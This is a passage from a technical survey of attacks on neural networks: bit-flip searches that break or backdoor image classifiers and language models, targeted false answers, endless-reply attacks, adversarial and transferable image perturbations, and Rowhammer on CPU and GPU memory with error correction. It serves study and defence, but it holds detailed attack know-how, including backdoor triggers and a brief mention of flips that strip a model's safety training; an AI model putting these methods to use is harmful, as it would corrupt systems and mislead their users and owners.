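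Part of the reason is that most random flips change a weight only slightly. Averaged over the eight positions, a flip changes the stored integer by about 32, a quarter of the change from flipping the top bit. Random flips also raise the loss about as often as they lower it, so their effects partly cancel, as with the random nudges in the 1,000-input example. But the main reason is that few weights have large gradients. A hundred random flips have only about a 1 in 72,000 chance of hitting even one bit in a particular set of 13. Other sets would work too, since different sample images can lead the search to different bits, but the bits in those sets are still a tiny share of the 93.5 million.

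When Rakin and colleagues flipped the top exponent bit of one random weight in the 32-bit floating-point version of ResNet-18, the network stopped working, so the control is not evidence that floating-point models are safe.

### Which bits and which layers

In INT8, an attacker nearly always wants to flip the top bit. In floating point, flipping the top exponent bit may crash the program. The sign bit is an obvious alternative, but flipping it has a large effect only if the weight is large. Guo and colleagues cite an earlier attack that flipped 500 sign bits in Qwen-1.8B, a small language model, and left it 94% accurate at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative.

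The damage also depends on which layer the flipped bits are in. Rakin and colleagues tested this with 20 flips per attack on a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell to 10.06%, the level of random guessing, when all the flips were in the first layer, but was still 84.61% when they were all in the last.

They attribute this to noise that grows as it passes through later layers. Another, simpler explanation is that a weight in the last layer feeds the score of one class, so damaging it directly affects only that class. The few weights in the first layer act on the whole image, and every later layer depends on their output.

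The pattern doesn't hold for every architecture. In ResNets, which have connections that skip over layers, the search spread its flips fairly evenly.

### What the attacker has to know

The Bit-Flip Attack requires the network's design, all of its weights and some typical inputs. Anyone can download the design and weights of an open model and use their own computer to find which bits to flip before accessing the victim's machine. The inputs don't need labels, because the search treats the undamaged network's answers as correct.

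The choice of inputs affects the result, though. In *ZeBRA*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2021) repeated the attack 50 times on several CIFAR-10 networks, drawing a new batch of 64 training images each time. About 26% of the runs failed to reduce the network's accuracy to chance within 50 bit flips.

Park and colleagues then showed that an attacker does not need real images. Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them and store the mean and standard deviation of those numbers from training. These statistics come with the weights and carry some information about the training data. Park and colleagues started from images of pure noise, gave each one a random label, and adjusted the pixels by gradient descent so that the network would assign that label and the numbers inside it would match the stored means and standard deviations. They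 used the finished images in the ordinary bit search. If the attack failed, they made a new batch and tried again.

On average, the original method needed 2.0 times as many flips as this one on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 times as many on ImageNet. Unadjusted noise failed every time, so the stored statistics and labels supply useful information.

Park and colleagues' comparison does not show that synthetic images are better than real ones. Their method can discard a bad batch, while the version of the original method they compared it with had to use whatever batch it drew. This baseline was also weak, needing 30 flips on average for an 8-bit ResNet-20. Rakin and colleagues, using batches twice as large, needed between 7 and 17 in their five runs.

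Most language models use normalisation that stores no such statistics, so this method can't be applied to them directly. But an attacker who needs ordinary text can find plenty.

### One flip in a language model

Language models have hundreds of times as many weights as these image classifiers, but flipping a single bit can still break one. Guo and colleagues found such a flip in each of the seven models they tested, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

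They also required the altered weight to stay between the smallest and largest weights already in its layer. This avoids crashes, and a check for abnormal values would miss the change. A flip can still make a typical weight many times larger without leaving this range, because a few extreme weights set the range and most of the others are far smaller.

The search scores each weight by multiplying the size of its gradient by the largest permitted change that one flip could make. No permitted change can exceed the width of the layer's range, so the size of the gradient times that width is an upper limit on the score. The search skips any weight whose limit is too low to matter. For the 14-billion-parameter model, it calculated only 15,569 scores. It then tried the 100 most promising flips on 100 test questions and kept the most damaging. The whole process took about 18 minutes on one GPU.

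MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack for models stored in BF16 and in INT8.

| Model | BF16, one flip | INT8 | Flips in INT8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% → 0% | 63% → 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% → 0% | 48% → 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% → 0% | 71% → 0% | 1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% → 0% | 67% → 5% | 1 |
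| Qwen3-14B | 77% → 0% | 79% → 8% | 1 |
| Gemma3-12B | 72% → 0% | 64% → 4% | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% → 0% | 69% → 0% | 1 |

INT8 gave less protection than the last column suggests. The software that converted these models leaves biases and normalisation weights in floating point because they take up little memory. When Guo and colleagues let the search include these values, a single flip broke each INT8 model, including Gemma.

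The score of zero is lower than the image classifiers' chance-level scores mostly because of how the test works. A broken image classifier still has to choose one of its classes, so it gets some answers right by luck, while a broken language model can write gibberish, which gets no credit. Users would see that gibberish, so the restriction on weight values does not hide the attack from them. *TFL*, by the same three researchers, acknowledges that people would easily notice this kind of failure.

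These are the best results of three runs, and the same 100 questions were used to select the flip and measure the damage, but the drops are too large for luck to be a plausible explanation. Flips chosen on MMLU also cut the accuracy of Llama and Qwen3-8B to zero on sentiment judgements and school mathematics. On ARC-Easy, a multiple-choice science test, their accuracy fell only to 32% and 41%, probably because that test compares the model's scores for the listed options and ignores anything else it might have written.

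The paper's counts of dangerous bits are less reliable. For Llama in INT8 on MMLU, one table lists 4 single-bit flips that each push accuracy below random guessing, and another lists 39.

The number of flips an attack needs depends on the search as well as the model. Guo and colleagues, who simulated all their flips, found that the older Bit-Flip Attack needed three to reduce the INT8 Llama's MMLU score to zero, and seven to reduce it to 7% when they added the range restriction. Their own method needed one flip. A published count is therefore only an upper limit on how many flips an attacker needs, because a better search may find a way to use fewer.

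### Super weights

Research on compressing language models identified single parameters, now called super weights, and found that setting just one of them to zero leaves the model unable to write sensible text. Super weights sit in an early layer's down-projection, the table of weights that returns the layer's widened working values to their normal width. A super weight produces an unusually large value that later layers depend on, which is one explanation for how a single parameter can matter so much.

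Many of the dangerous bits that Guo and colleagues found in Llama also lie in the down-projection of layer 1, near the start of the network. This suggests that the bits may belong to super weights, but Guo and colleagues didn't test that, and in Gemma the dangerous bits cluster in layers 11 to 17 instead.

Super weights can't be the whole explanation. When Guo and colleagues excluded that down-projection from the search, they still found 18 single flips that reduced Llama's accuracy to near zero, most of them in the down-projection of layer 0. A flip can ruin a weight that the model depends on, but it can also turn an unimportant weight into a large one that disrupts everything after it. Deleting weights doesn't reveal this second kind of attack, and guarding a short list of super weights wouldn't prevent it.

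### How often one flip is enough

Guo and colleagues searched for the most harmful bit. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing search methods find bits that do harm when flipped alone. They used five methods to choose 64 bits each in three language models, then simulated the INT8 flips one at a time.

The results varied widely across search methods and models. In Mistral-7B, flipping any one of 62 of the 64 bits chosen by a search called AttentionBreaker removed at least half of the model's original MMLU accuracy of 64.1%. The Bit-Flip Attack's search found 44 such bits among its 64, a method that uses no real text found 12, and the remaining two methods found one each. In Gemma-2-2B, which originally scored 54.4%, only the Bit-Flip Attack's search found any such bits, and it found three.

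Llama-2-7B is probably no tougher than Mistral, even though flipping only one of its 64 AttentionBreaker bits removed half its accuracy. The undamaged model scores just 47.1%, so even a fall to the 25% expected from guessing is a relative drop of only 47%. For at least 60 of those bits, the damaged model's most likely next token was something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90% of questions. The accuracy figure must come from comparing only the four options with each other, which hides how badly the model failed.

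Wang and colleagues then flipped the same bit positions in nine vision-language models, which join an existing language model to a component that processes images. Further training has usually altered the language model's weights. If the same flips still work, an attacker could find them in the public language model and then attack the vision model without searching again. All 64 AttentionBreaker bits from Llama-2 removed at least half the accuracy of all three vision models built on it. In the three models built on Mistral, 62 or 63 did. The vision tests require a written answer, so accuracy can fall below 25%, which makes a collapse easier to see.

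A test that measures only accuracy can miss a flipped bit. The Bit-Flip Attack's search chose at least 14 bits in Llama-2 whose flips lowered its accuracy by less than a tenth but made it give the same answer, usually "A", to more than half of the questions.

Gemma resisted bit flips better than the other model families in both studies. Guo and colleagues found no single bit flip in the INT8 weights of Gemma3-12B that pushed its performance below random guessing. Wang and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be that the models differ in how strongly they depend on a few very large internal values. This explanation would fit the work on super weights, but they haven't tested it.

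### A claim of a single flip in hardware

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?*, claim to have flipped one chosen bit of a language model in real memory. They report that the flip took as little as 31.7 seconds and reduced accuracy from 73.5% to 0%. They describe the attack as remote, but the attacker must first get a program running on the victim's machine.

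The preprint's findings need independent confirmation. It describes the software tests in terms of groups of "500-bit flip units", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that one bit is enough. It also counts flips in a model file's header as reducing accuracy to zero, although a damaged header would most likely stop the file from loading.

Researchers have also used bit flips to weaken a model's safety training, so that it complies with requests it would otherwise refuse.

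### Changing the answer to a chosen question

*TFL* describes a less conspicuous attack that changes the answers to two chosen questions. The false answers were John Adams or William Henry Harrison, depending on the model, for the first president of the United States, and Mount Chimborazo for the highest mountain in the world.

The search is similar to the one Guo and colleagues used, with two changes. It now tries to lower a loss that measures how unlikely the model is to produce the words of the false answer. When comparing candidate flips, it also subtracts points for damage on unrelated material.

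Both false answers appeared in all three models tested. Qwen3-8B took 4 bit flips in INT8 and 3 in BF16. A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model took 7 in each format, and Llama-3.1-8B took 13 in INT8 and 14 in BF16.

The number of flips the attack needs depends largely on how much probability the model already gives the false answer, which is another way to measure the margin described in the previous section. The undamaged Qwen3-8B gave George Washington almost all of the probability. It gave the words of "William Henry Harrison" an average probability of about 1 in 1,800, and one flip was enough to change the answer to that name. It gave "Sakiko", a Japanese name with no connection to the question, a probability of about 1 in 5 million, and the attack took eight flips. Changing both answers to unrelated names took 32 flips and left the model with a score of 60% on school mathematics, compared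 with 81% after the attack that used the plausible pair.

In the main experiments, *TFL* restricts the search to the final layer, where each row of weights produces the score of one token. Rakin and colleagues found this layer a poor target for wrecking an image classifier. Flips there do only local damage, which is what a targeted attack needs. When the search could choose from all of Llama's layers, it needed only 4 flips to change the two answers, but the model then scored zero on mathematics.

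The attack's side effects are hard to judge. After it, the INT8 version of Qwen3-8B scored 81% on mathematics and 48% on trivia, but the main results compare these scores with those from other attacks, not with an undamaged model's. Guo and colleagues' earlier paper reports 62% for the undamaged Qwen3-8B on the same mathematics test, but that score can't serve as a baseline. It is lower than the attacked model's score here, so the two papers must have tested the model differently.

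*TFL* also describes a Rowhammer setup for making the flips on an older desktop with 8 gigabytes of DDR3 memory. An 8-billion-parameter model in INT8 would fill all of that memory, and the other models need more, so the reported scores presumably come from simulated flips.

### Replies that do not end

Bit flips can also cost users money by keeping a model from ending its reply. Many providers charge for each token generated, so users pay for the extra output even if the first line of each reply is correct. *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (Lin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to cause this in mixture-of-experts models. Each main layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for every token and uses only the top few.

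A model ends its reply by producing a special end token. Lin and colleagues counted how often each expert was active when the model produced that token and when it did not. Some experts were rarely active except at the end. For each of these experts, the attack flips three bits in the router to lower the expert's score, so that the router stops selecting it. The search for these bits needs only one pass through the model, because it can store the router's inputs and recalculate the scores for each possible flip.

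They simulated the attack on four models and limited each reply to 1,024 tokens, so the "infinite" loops in the paper's title are replies that reach this limit. The table shows results for judging whether a film review is positive, a task with very short answers. In this version of the attack, the targeted experts are spread across the whole model.

| Model | Flips | Average length, relative to normal | Accuracy |
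|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 111 | 51 times | 81% → 92% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 48 | 1.2 times | 86% → 84% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 120 | 445 times | 92% → 0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75 | 5.7 times | 94% → 88% |

Lin and colleagues say that the attack largely preserves the meaning of replies. That is a fair description of Mixtral here, but not of DeepSeek, whose accuracy on this task fell to 2% even when they targeted only six experts in one layer, with 18 flips. The task is also a large part of why replies grew by such huge multiples. If the normal answer is one or two tokens long, any reply that reaches the limit is hundreds of times longer. When Mixtral answered questions about a passage of text, the same 111 flips made its replies only 48% longer.

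The paper's most prominent figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from switching the experts off by hand, not from flipping bits. Not all of the lengthening is specific to experts that end replies. Switching off 50 random experts in Mixtral made its answers on a news-sorting task almost eight times as long.

The GPT-OSS results match, digit for digit, those from switching the same experts off by hand. A plausible reason is that the attack on GPT-OSS flips bits in the bias, a fixed number the router adds to each expert's score, instead of in the weights. If a flip makes the bias negative enough, the router never picks that expert, whatever the input. In the other three models, an expert's score depends on many weights multiplied by changing inputs, so three flips can only make the router less likely to pick it.

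## Changing predictions through the input, alone or with altered weights

Anyone who can send a network an input can try to change its prediction without access to the weights. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues showed in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* that changes too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier give the wrong answer. Other networks often misclassified the altered images too. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, the single step ε × sign(g) derived earlier.

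Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, relied on the stronger attack that takes many small steps, called projected gradient descent (PGD). It repeats the step

x ← clip(x + α × sign(g)),

where α is a step size smaller than the limit ε and g is a freshly calculated gradient. The clip operation takes any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value and returns it to the nearest permitted one. Suppose a pixel starts at 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the limit is 8 and the step is 3. Three upward steps would take it to 103, 106 and 109, so clipping sets the last value to 108. If the gradient for that pixel then changes sign, the next step takes it back to 105.

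Madry and colleagues also turned the attack into a defence, known as adversarial training. For each batch of training images, they ran PGD against the current network and then adjusted the weights to classify the altered images correctly. In other words, training looks for the weights W that minimise the average of

max over d of loss(x + d, W), with every |d_i| ≤ ε.

The drawback is that training takes more computation. Each step of the attack needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so a ten-step attack multiplies the computation by roughly eleven.

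### How robust the best networks are

Researchers compare such defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Its test with the most entries uses CIFAR-10 images and allows the attacker to change every colour value by up to 8 out of 255. The benchmark runs AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, against each network. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly.

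The first three rows of the table come from the leaderboard in late 2020. The last comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares 186 robust models published up to 2024.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Madry and colleagues' adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
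| Most robust model in Bunzel's comparison | 93.6% | 75.28% |

The most robust network still gets about a quarter of the images wrong under attack, on a task with only ten classes. The true error rate could be higher, because a better attack might find harmful changes that AutoAttack misses. The leaderboard exists partly because many published defences had only seemed to work. Four of the defences listed in 2020 had a robust accuracy below 1.5%.

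Robust models are also less accurate on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison makes about 13 times as many mistakes as the best ordinary model, which is right 99.5% of the time. Some of that gap comes from architecture. The robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary model by 12.0 percentage points on average, but they trail ordinary models of the same or a similar design by only 7.6. The gap is larger on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. There, the ten most robust models trail the best ordinary model by 21 points on average.

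Language models that accept images have the same weakness. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tested LLaVA, an open model that connects the CLIP image encoder to a language model. Its average score on four sets of questions about images was 54.5% without an attack. A refined version of PGD with the same limit of 8 out of 255 reduced this to 12.5%. A longer attack, which tried several reference answers and retried the images on which earlier attempts had failed, reduced it to 0%.

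Their main robust version scored 49.4% on clean images and 30.2% under the longer attack. It used an encoder that other researchers had adversarially trained on a very large collection of images and captions. Without such an encoder, adversarial training lowered LLaVA's clean score to 36.5% and left its score under attack at 0%.

Malik and colleagues also tried a defence that needs much less computation, adding random noise to each image before the ordinary LLaVA processes it. Under attack, LLaVA then scored about as well as the robust models, even when the attacker expected noise and averaged over many noisy copies. They caution that the defence doesn't give this benefit against an attacker who knows everything about it and adapts to it.

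Companies keep the weights of commercial models secret, so an attacker has to build the image using other networks and hope that it transfers. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, used open image encoders to try to make commercial models describe a picture of the researchers' choice instead of the one they received. With changes of up to 16 out of 255, they succeeded 60% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 97% of the time on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. With a limit of 4, every attack they tested was weak against GPT-6 Astra.

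The main tests used 100 pairs of images and relied on another language model to judge success, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. GPT-6 Astra's success rate was 60% in those tests but 68% in the same paper's study of the method's components.

### One pattern for many images

These attacks calculate a separate change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single small pattern v that changes the prediction for most images:

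f(x + v) ≠ f(x) for most x.

To find one, an attacker goes through a set of sample images and gradually adjusts v until it fools the network on most of them.

The earlier example with 1,000 inputs helps explain why such patterns exist. Its score is a weighted sum, so adding v shifts the score by Σ w_i v_i whatever the input values are, and the same v is the worst change for every set of values. In a deep network, different images switch on different units, so the gradient varies from image to image and v has to be a compromise between images.

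An attacker can prepare v before the victim's camera takes a picture. *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (Sadi, Talukder and colleagues, 2021) proposes storing v on the victim's device and adding it to each image inside the accelerator. Malware or a hidden circuit would switch the attack on. The paper argues that the attacker needs to know only what kind of task the network performs, because universal patterns often transfer between networks.

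The attack by Sadi and colleagues exploits how a convolutional layer slides a small table of weights, called a filter, across an image, multiplies the weights by the pixel values, and adds up the products. The attack places rows of the pattern v between rows of the image x and repeats the rows of the filter to match. Each sum then contains the filter applied to x plus the filter applied to v, which equals the filter applied to x + v. The change happens after the camera has delivered its image, so a detector that looks for adversarial noise in the camera's output finds nothing. Sadi and colleagues demonstrated the attack by running the convolution software together with a simulated hardware design.

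The malware version needs administrator rights, which would also let an attacker replace the weights or falsify the answer directly. The main reason to add a pattern instead is stealth, since the stored model and the camera's image both remain correct.

Adding the same pattern to every input is also equivalent to altering the network. If b holds the first layer's biases, the fixed numbers that it adds to its sums, then

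W(x + v) + b = Wx + (b + Wv).

If the first layer is fully connected, an attacker who changes its biases by Wv therefore gets exactly the same predictions as one who adds v to every image. A convolutional layer usually has only one bias per filter, so changing its biases can't reproduce a pattern whose effect varies across the image.

An integrity check could catch the injected pattern if it happens after the attacker adds it. If the camera attaches a MAC to each frame and the accelerator checks it just before the first multiplication, x + v fails. If the check happens when the frame enters main memory, x passes and the attacker adds v afterwards. The attacker must also be unable to tamper with the checking circuit, which can't be assured if the accelerator contains the hidden circuit. No such check helps against the stickers on a stop sign described earlier.

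### Backdoors that need altered bits and a trigger

An input change d and a weight change D together change the score by Wd + Dx + Dd. The last term is usually tiny, but an attacker can make it large. Suppose one corner pixel is 0 (black) in all ordinary images, and its INT8 weight is also 0, with a scale factor of 0.01. Flipping the bit worth 64 changes the weight to 0.64. Ordinary images still get the same score, because 0.64 × 0 is 0. Setting the pixel to 1 without altering the weight has no effect either, because 1 × 0 is 0. Making both changes raises the score by 0.64, all of it from Dd.

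A backdoor made by flipping bits aims for this behaviour in a full network. In the previous section's attacks on two chosen questions, the attacker had to pick the questions before flipping the bits. A backdoor gives the attacker more freedom, because they can add the same trigger pattern to any image later.

*NeuroAttack* (Venceslai, Marchisio and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which the input itself causes the bit flips. Someone in the chip's supply chain hides small switches in the circuit, each of which passes on either a weight's stored bit or its inverse. A comparator makes the switches pass on the inverse when a chosen neuron's output exceeds a threshold. The trigger is a noise pattern designed to push the neuron over that threshold, which ordinary images should not do. For spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses, the design counts pulses instead.

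This attack aims to destroy accuracy rather than produce a particular answer. Venceslai and colleagues chose where to put the switches using a gradient search much like those in the previous section. When they flipped bits directly, without a trigger, 30 flips ruined two networks that read handwritten digits, and four flips reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 79% to about 10%, the level of guessing.

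While the trigger is absent, the network uses the correct weights. The stored bits don't change even when the trigger is present, so comparing the memory's contents with a published hash wouldn't reveal the attack. But the attacker has to know the weights when the chip is made. If the owner later installs a retrained model, the switches will invert bits that the attacker didn't choose.

Other researchers flip the bits in memory after the owner has loaded the model, so they don't need access to the factory. Targeted Bit Trojan (2020) needed 84 flips to plant a backdoor in a CIFAR-10 network, and OneFlip, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, needs one. Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) report both figures in *ROBBIN* and argue that the number of chosen flips is a poor measure of how well an attack works on a real machine. Targeted Bit Trojan assumes that the attacker can flip any bit. In practice,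 Rowhammer can flip only a sparse set of cells, which differs between memory devices, as *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) also explains. Rowhammer also flips other vulnerable bits near the chosen one.

Roy and colleagues tested how these extra flips affect OneFlip, using two networks with 32-bit weights and memory modules from three manufacturers, labelled A, B and C. Without an attack, ResNet-20 scored 90.2% and VGG-16 scored 93.3%. Attack success is the share of images containing the trigger that the network assigned to the attacker's class. OneFlip worked well on ResNet-20 with module A but did worse in the other combinations.

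| Network | Module | Clean accuracy after OneFlip | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | B | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| ResNet-20 | C | 64.2% | 66.7% |
| VGG-16 | A | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| VGG-16 | B | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| VGG-16 | C | 66.7% | 70.1% |

This fits the earlier finding that about one random flip in 64 seriously harms a network with 32-bit weights. At that rate, 44 extra flips have about an even chance of including a serious one. The test may somewhat overstate this problem for OneFlip, though, because Roy and colleagues disturbed each memory page long enough to make its flips repeatable, and longer disturbance causes more flips.

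Their own attack includes the extra flips in its design. They first recorded which bits flip reliably on each page of a memory module. For each part of the model, they then used gradients to estimate which vulnerable pages would help the backdoor most if they held that part. They tried each of the 20 most promising pages by running the model with all of that page's flips applied, and kept the page that raised attack success the most without letting clean accuracy fall below a set minimum.

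On all three modules, the attack succeeded close to 90% of the time or more, and clean accuracy stayed above 83%. The attack on the 8-bit ResNet-20 took 70 to 86 bit flips and lowered the network's clean accuracy from 90.7% to an average of 85.4%. The 8-bit VGG-16 lost about 2 points. The attack also succeeded 97.7% of the time on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. That network's reported clean accuracy before the attack is 88.8%, far above the 75.8% that Rakin and colleagues measured for an 8-bit ResNet-50, so the two papers probably measured accuracy differently.

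The flipped bits account for only part of these results. The trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, which covers about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image. On the undamaged ResNet-20, this patch alone produced the attacker's answer for 62% of images with 8-bit weights and 49% with 32-bit weights, so it was already a fairly effective, though visible, universal perturbation. The flips raised success to 95% and 90% on the same memory module. In terms of the formula, Wd accounted for more than half of the success rate, whereas it contributed nothing in the corner-pixel example.

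### Why accuracy tests miss these backdoors

An accuracy test runs labelled images through the network and counts the mistakes. None of the images contains the trigger, so the test measures only the behaviour that the attacker tried to preserve, however many ordinary images the owner adds. The owner can't try every possible trigger either. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels in three colour channels contains 300 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are 256^300 possible patches even if the owner knows where to put them.

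The backdoors differ in how well they preserve ordinary behaviour. An accuracy test cannot detect the hidden switches in *NeuroAttack* until the trigger appears. The five-point loss in ResNet-20, however, is large enough to measure. On 500 labelled images, it means about 75 mistakes instead of 50, an increase that chance alone rarely causes. An accuracy test would easily detect OneFlip's losses in the table.

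The owner would have to run that test on the copy of the model in memory, after the attack. Owners usually test a model before they put it into service, when the bits are still correct. If they become suspicious later and reload the file to inspect it, they get a clean copy. Roy and colleagues point out that this also defeats backdoor detection tools, which can only examine the copy they receive. The researchers did not test their attack against continuous monitoring of the running model.

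### Whether a defence carries over to the other side

Most robust training protects against changes to either inputs or weights. To test whether protection against one helps with the other, Tsai and colleagues extended PGD to both. Each of the attack's 100 steps changed every pixel and every weight, with separate limits for pixels and weights. They repeated the attack with many combinations of limits and summarised the accuracies in a single score, the area under the curve (AUC).

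Training against one kind of change gave little or no protection against the other. Adversarial training on images left the network more vulnerable to weight changes than ordinary training did. One possible reason is that the attack could change every weight by the same absolute amount. If adversarial training makes some weights smaller, that amount is larger in proportion to them. The network trained against weight changes resisted input changes only slightly better than an ordinary one.

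The best result came from combining adversarial images with a penalty on sensitivity to weight changes. Tsai and colleagues took the penalty from their bound on how far such changes can move the margin. The combination raised the AUC by about 24% over adversarial training alone, and it also beat a network trained with penalties for both weight and input changes but without adversarial images. The bound can fail, as shown earlier, so a low penalty does not guarantee low sensitivity, though the penalty can still be useful in training. The networks were also tiny, with four layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, and were tested only on handwritten digits.

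Tsai and colleagues dismissed adversarial training on weights alone as meaningless because the attack and the training would both adjust the weights. Wu and colleagues had already used a similar idea in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020). For each batch, their method creates adversarial images, then temporarily changes the weights to make the network do worse on those images. It calculates the training update using the changed weights and then removes the temporary change. The network thus learns weights that still work when they are changed slightly.

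On RobustBench, a network trained this way without extra data had a clean accuracy of 85.36% and a robust accuracy of 56.17%. In late 2020, the next-best entry with the same architecture and no extra data had a robust accuracy 2.7 points lower. With extra data, the method's robust accuracy rose to 60.04%, below the 62.76% of another network with the same architecture. RobustBench tests only attacks on inputs, so these gains show that changing weights during training can improve robustness to input changes.

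The rank-one identity from earlier suggests why tolerance to weight changes may help with input changes more than the reverse. Every input change has an equivalent weight change that is proportionally no larger, so a network that tolerated every weight change up to a certain size would also tolerate the matching input changes, but the reverse doesn't follow. The two sets of experiments are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it, because they measured the size of changes differently from the identity.

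Neither study flipped any bits. Tsai and colleagues trained their networks against changes of at most 0.02, spread over all the weights, so there is little reason to expect their training to protect against a flipped exponent bit. Such training might help more with 8-bit weights, where each flip has a limited effect.

Training against altered inputs could also weaken a backdoor, because Roy and colleagues' trigger had more than half of its effect even with unaltered weights. But the usual adversarial training prepares a network for changes of up to 8 out of 255 in every pixel, while their trigger can change a tenth of the image by any amount.

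## How memory faults reach the weights, and what error correction stops

Researchers made most of the bit flips described so far by changing a number in software. An attacker who only shares a machine with the victim has to cause a physical fault instead. The most studied such fault is Rowhammer, which requires only rapid, repeated access to memory that belongs to the attacker's own program.

### How Rowhammer flips a bit

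The charge that holds a bit in a DRAM cell slowly leaks away, so each row of cells must be refreshed, which means reading it and writing it back at full charge. In current graphics memory, the memory controller, the circuit that manages access to the chips, makes them refresh every row at least once every 32 milliseconds.

A row holds one or two kilobytes, and tens of thousands of rows form a bank. The chip has to activate a whole row to read even one byte from it. Each activation makes cells in nearby rows leak charge slightly faster, and thousands of activations before the next refresh can drain a weak cell so far that it reads as the opposite value. The row that the attacker keeps activating is called the aggressor, and the row whose bits flip is called the victim.

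The next refresh reads the wrong value and writes it back at full charge, so the damage remains. The operating system's access checks don't prevent this, because the attacker never accesses the victim's row.

Measurements collected in *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) show that flipping a bit generally takes fewer activations in newer memory. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a later attack from the same University of Toronto group, added the figures for GDDR6, the memory on many graphics cards.

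| Memory | Typical use | Activations needed for a first flip |
|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | older PCs and servers | 139,000 |
| HBM2 | data-centre GPUs | about 20,000 |
| GDDR6 | graphics cards | 12,300 to 15,800 |
| DDR4 | PCs and servers | 10,000 |
| LPDDR4 | phones | 4,800 |

A bank can start a new activation about every 45 nanoseconds, so 12,300 activations take just over half a millisecond. If the chips had no built-in defence, there would be plenty of time to complete them between refreshes.

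Since DDR4, most memory chips have had a defence against Rowhammer called target row refresh. The chip detects rows with unusually many activations and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a few rows at a time, and since 2020 researchers have repeatedly found ways to keep a heavily activated row from being detected.

### From flipped cells to wrong answers

Yao and colleagues used Rowhammer against neural networks in *DeepHammer* (2020). They present their attack as the first hardware-based one on quantized networks, which store their weights as low-precision integers. The attacker runs a program on the victim's machine without administrator rights. This program can read the model's file but not change it.

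The attacker first surveys their own memory to find out which cells flip and in which direction, then searches for damaging bits only among the flips that this memory can produce. This restricts the search severely. Operating systems hand out memory in 4-kilobyte pages, each holding 4,096 INT8 weights. To change a particular bit from 1 to 0, the attacker needs a physical page where the cell at exactly that position flips from 1 to 0. The operating system also has to place the right part of the model in that page before the hammering starts.

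Yao and colleagues tested 12 network designs for images and speech. Between 2 and 24 bit flips reduced each one to guessing, and the attack took minutes. Extra flips alongside the chosen ones made the attack less damaging. Roy and colleagues later found that stray flips also spoil a backdoor, but because they lower accuracy on ordinary inputs.

DeepHammer attacked the main processor's memory, but most large models now run on GPUs. GPUHammer, by Lin and colleagues, was the first paper to show Rowhammer working on a separate graphics card. Nvidia doesn't disclose which addresses share a memory bank, so the team worked this out from small differences in timing. GPU memory also takes about four times as long to respond as a main processor's, so they issued many accesses in parallel to make up for the delay.

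On an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6, the researchers found eight bit flips across four memory banks. A single flip in the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight lowered the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points. The largest drop, which Tom's Hardware reported as 80% to 0.1%, left the model no better than guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The smallest drop was probably AlexNet's. AlexNet gets only about 56% right undamaged, so its smaller drop doesn't suggest that it resists bit flips better.

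The attacker in these tests has to share the GPU with the victim, as happens when a cloud service has several customers take turns using the same card. Lin and colleagues also assumed that the card's error correction was off. In July 2025 Nvidia urged customers to turn it on, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Three more GPU attacks, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, followed in April 2026. They target page tables, which translate a program's addresses into physical locations. A flip there can redirect the attacker's program to someone else's memory, including the main processor's. GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only with the machine's IOMMU turned off, but GPUBreach worked even with this hardware limiting which parts of main memory a device can reach. GDDRHammer also produced far more flips than the others. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system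 control* gives an average of 129 per bank, while the GPUThor paper lists 94.8. Error correction still stopped all three attacks in practice, because flips were too rare for two to land close together.

### How error correction works

Error-correcting memory stores a few check bits with each block of data, called a word. These cards use a type of code called SECDED (single error correction, double error detection).

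Each check bit records whether a chosen group of data bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. On every read, the hardware recalculates the check bits and notes which no longer match. A small code with four data bits and four check bits, A to D, shows the principle.

| Data bit | Checks that include it |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, B, D |
| 3 | A, C, D |
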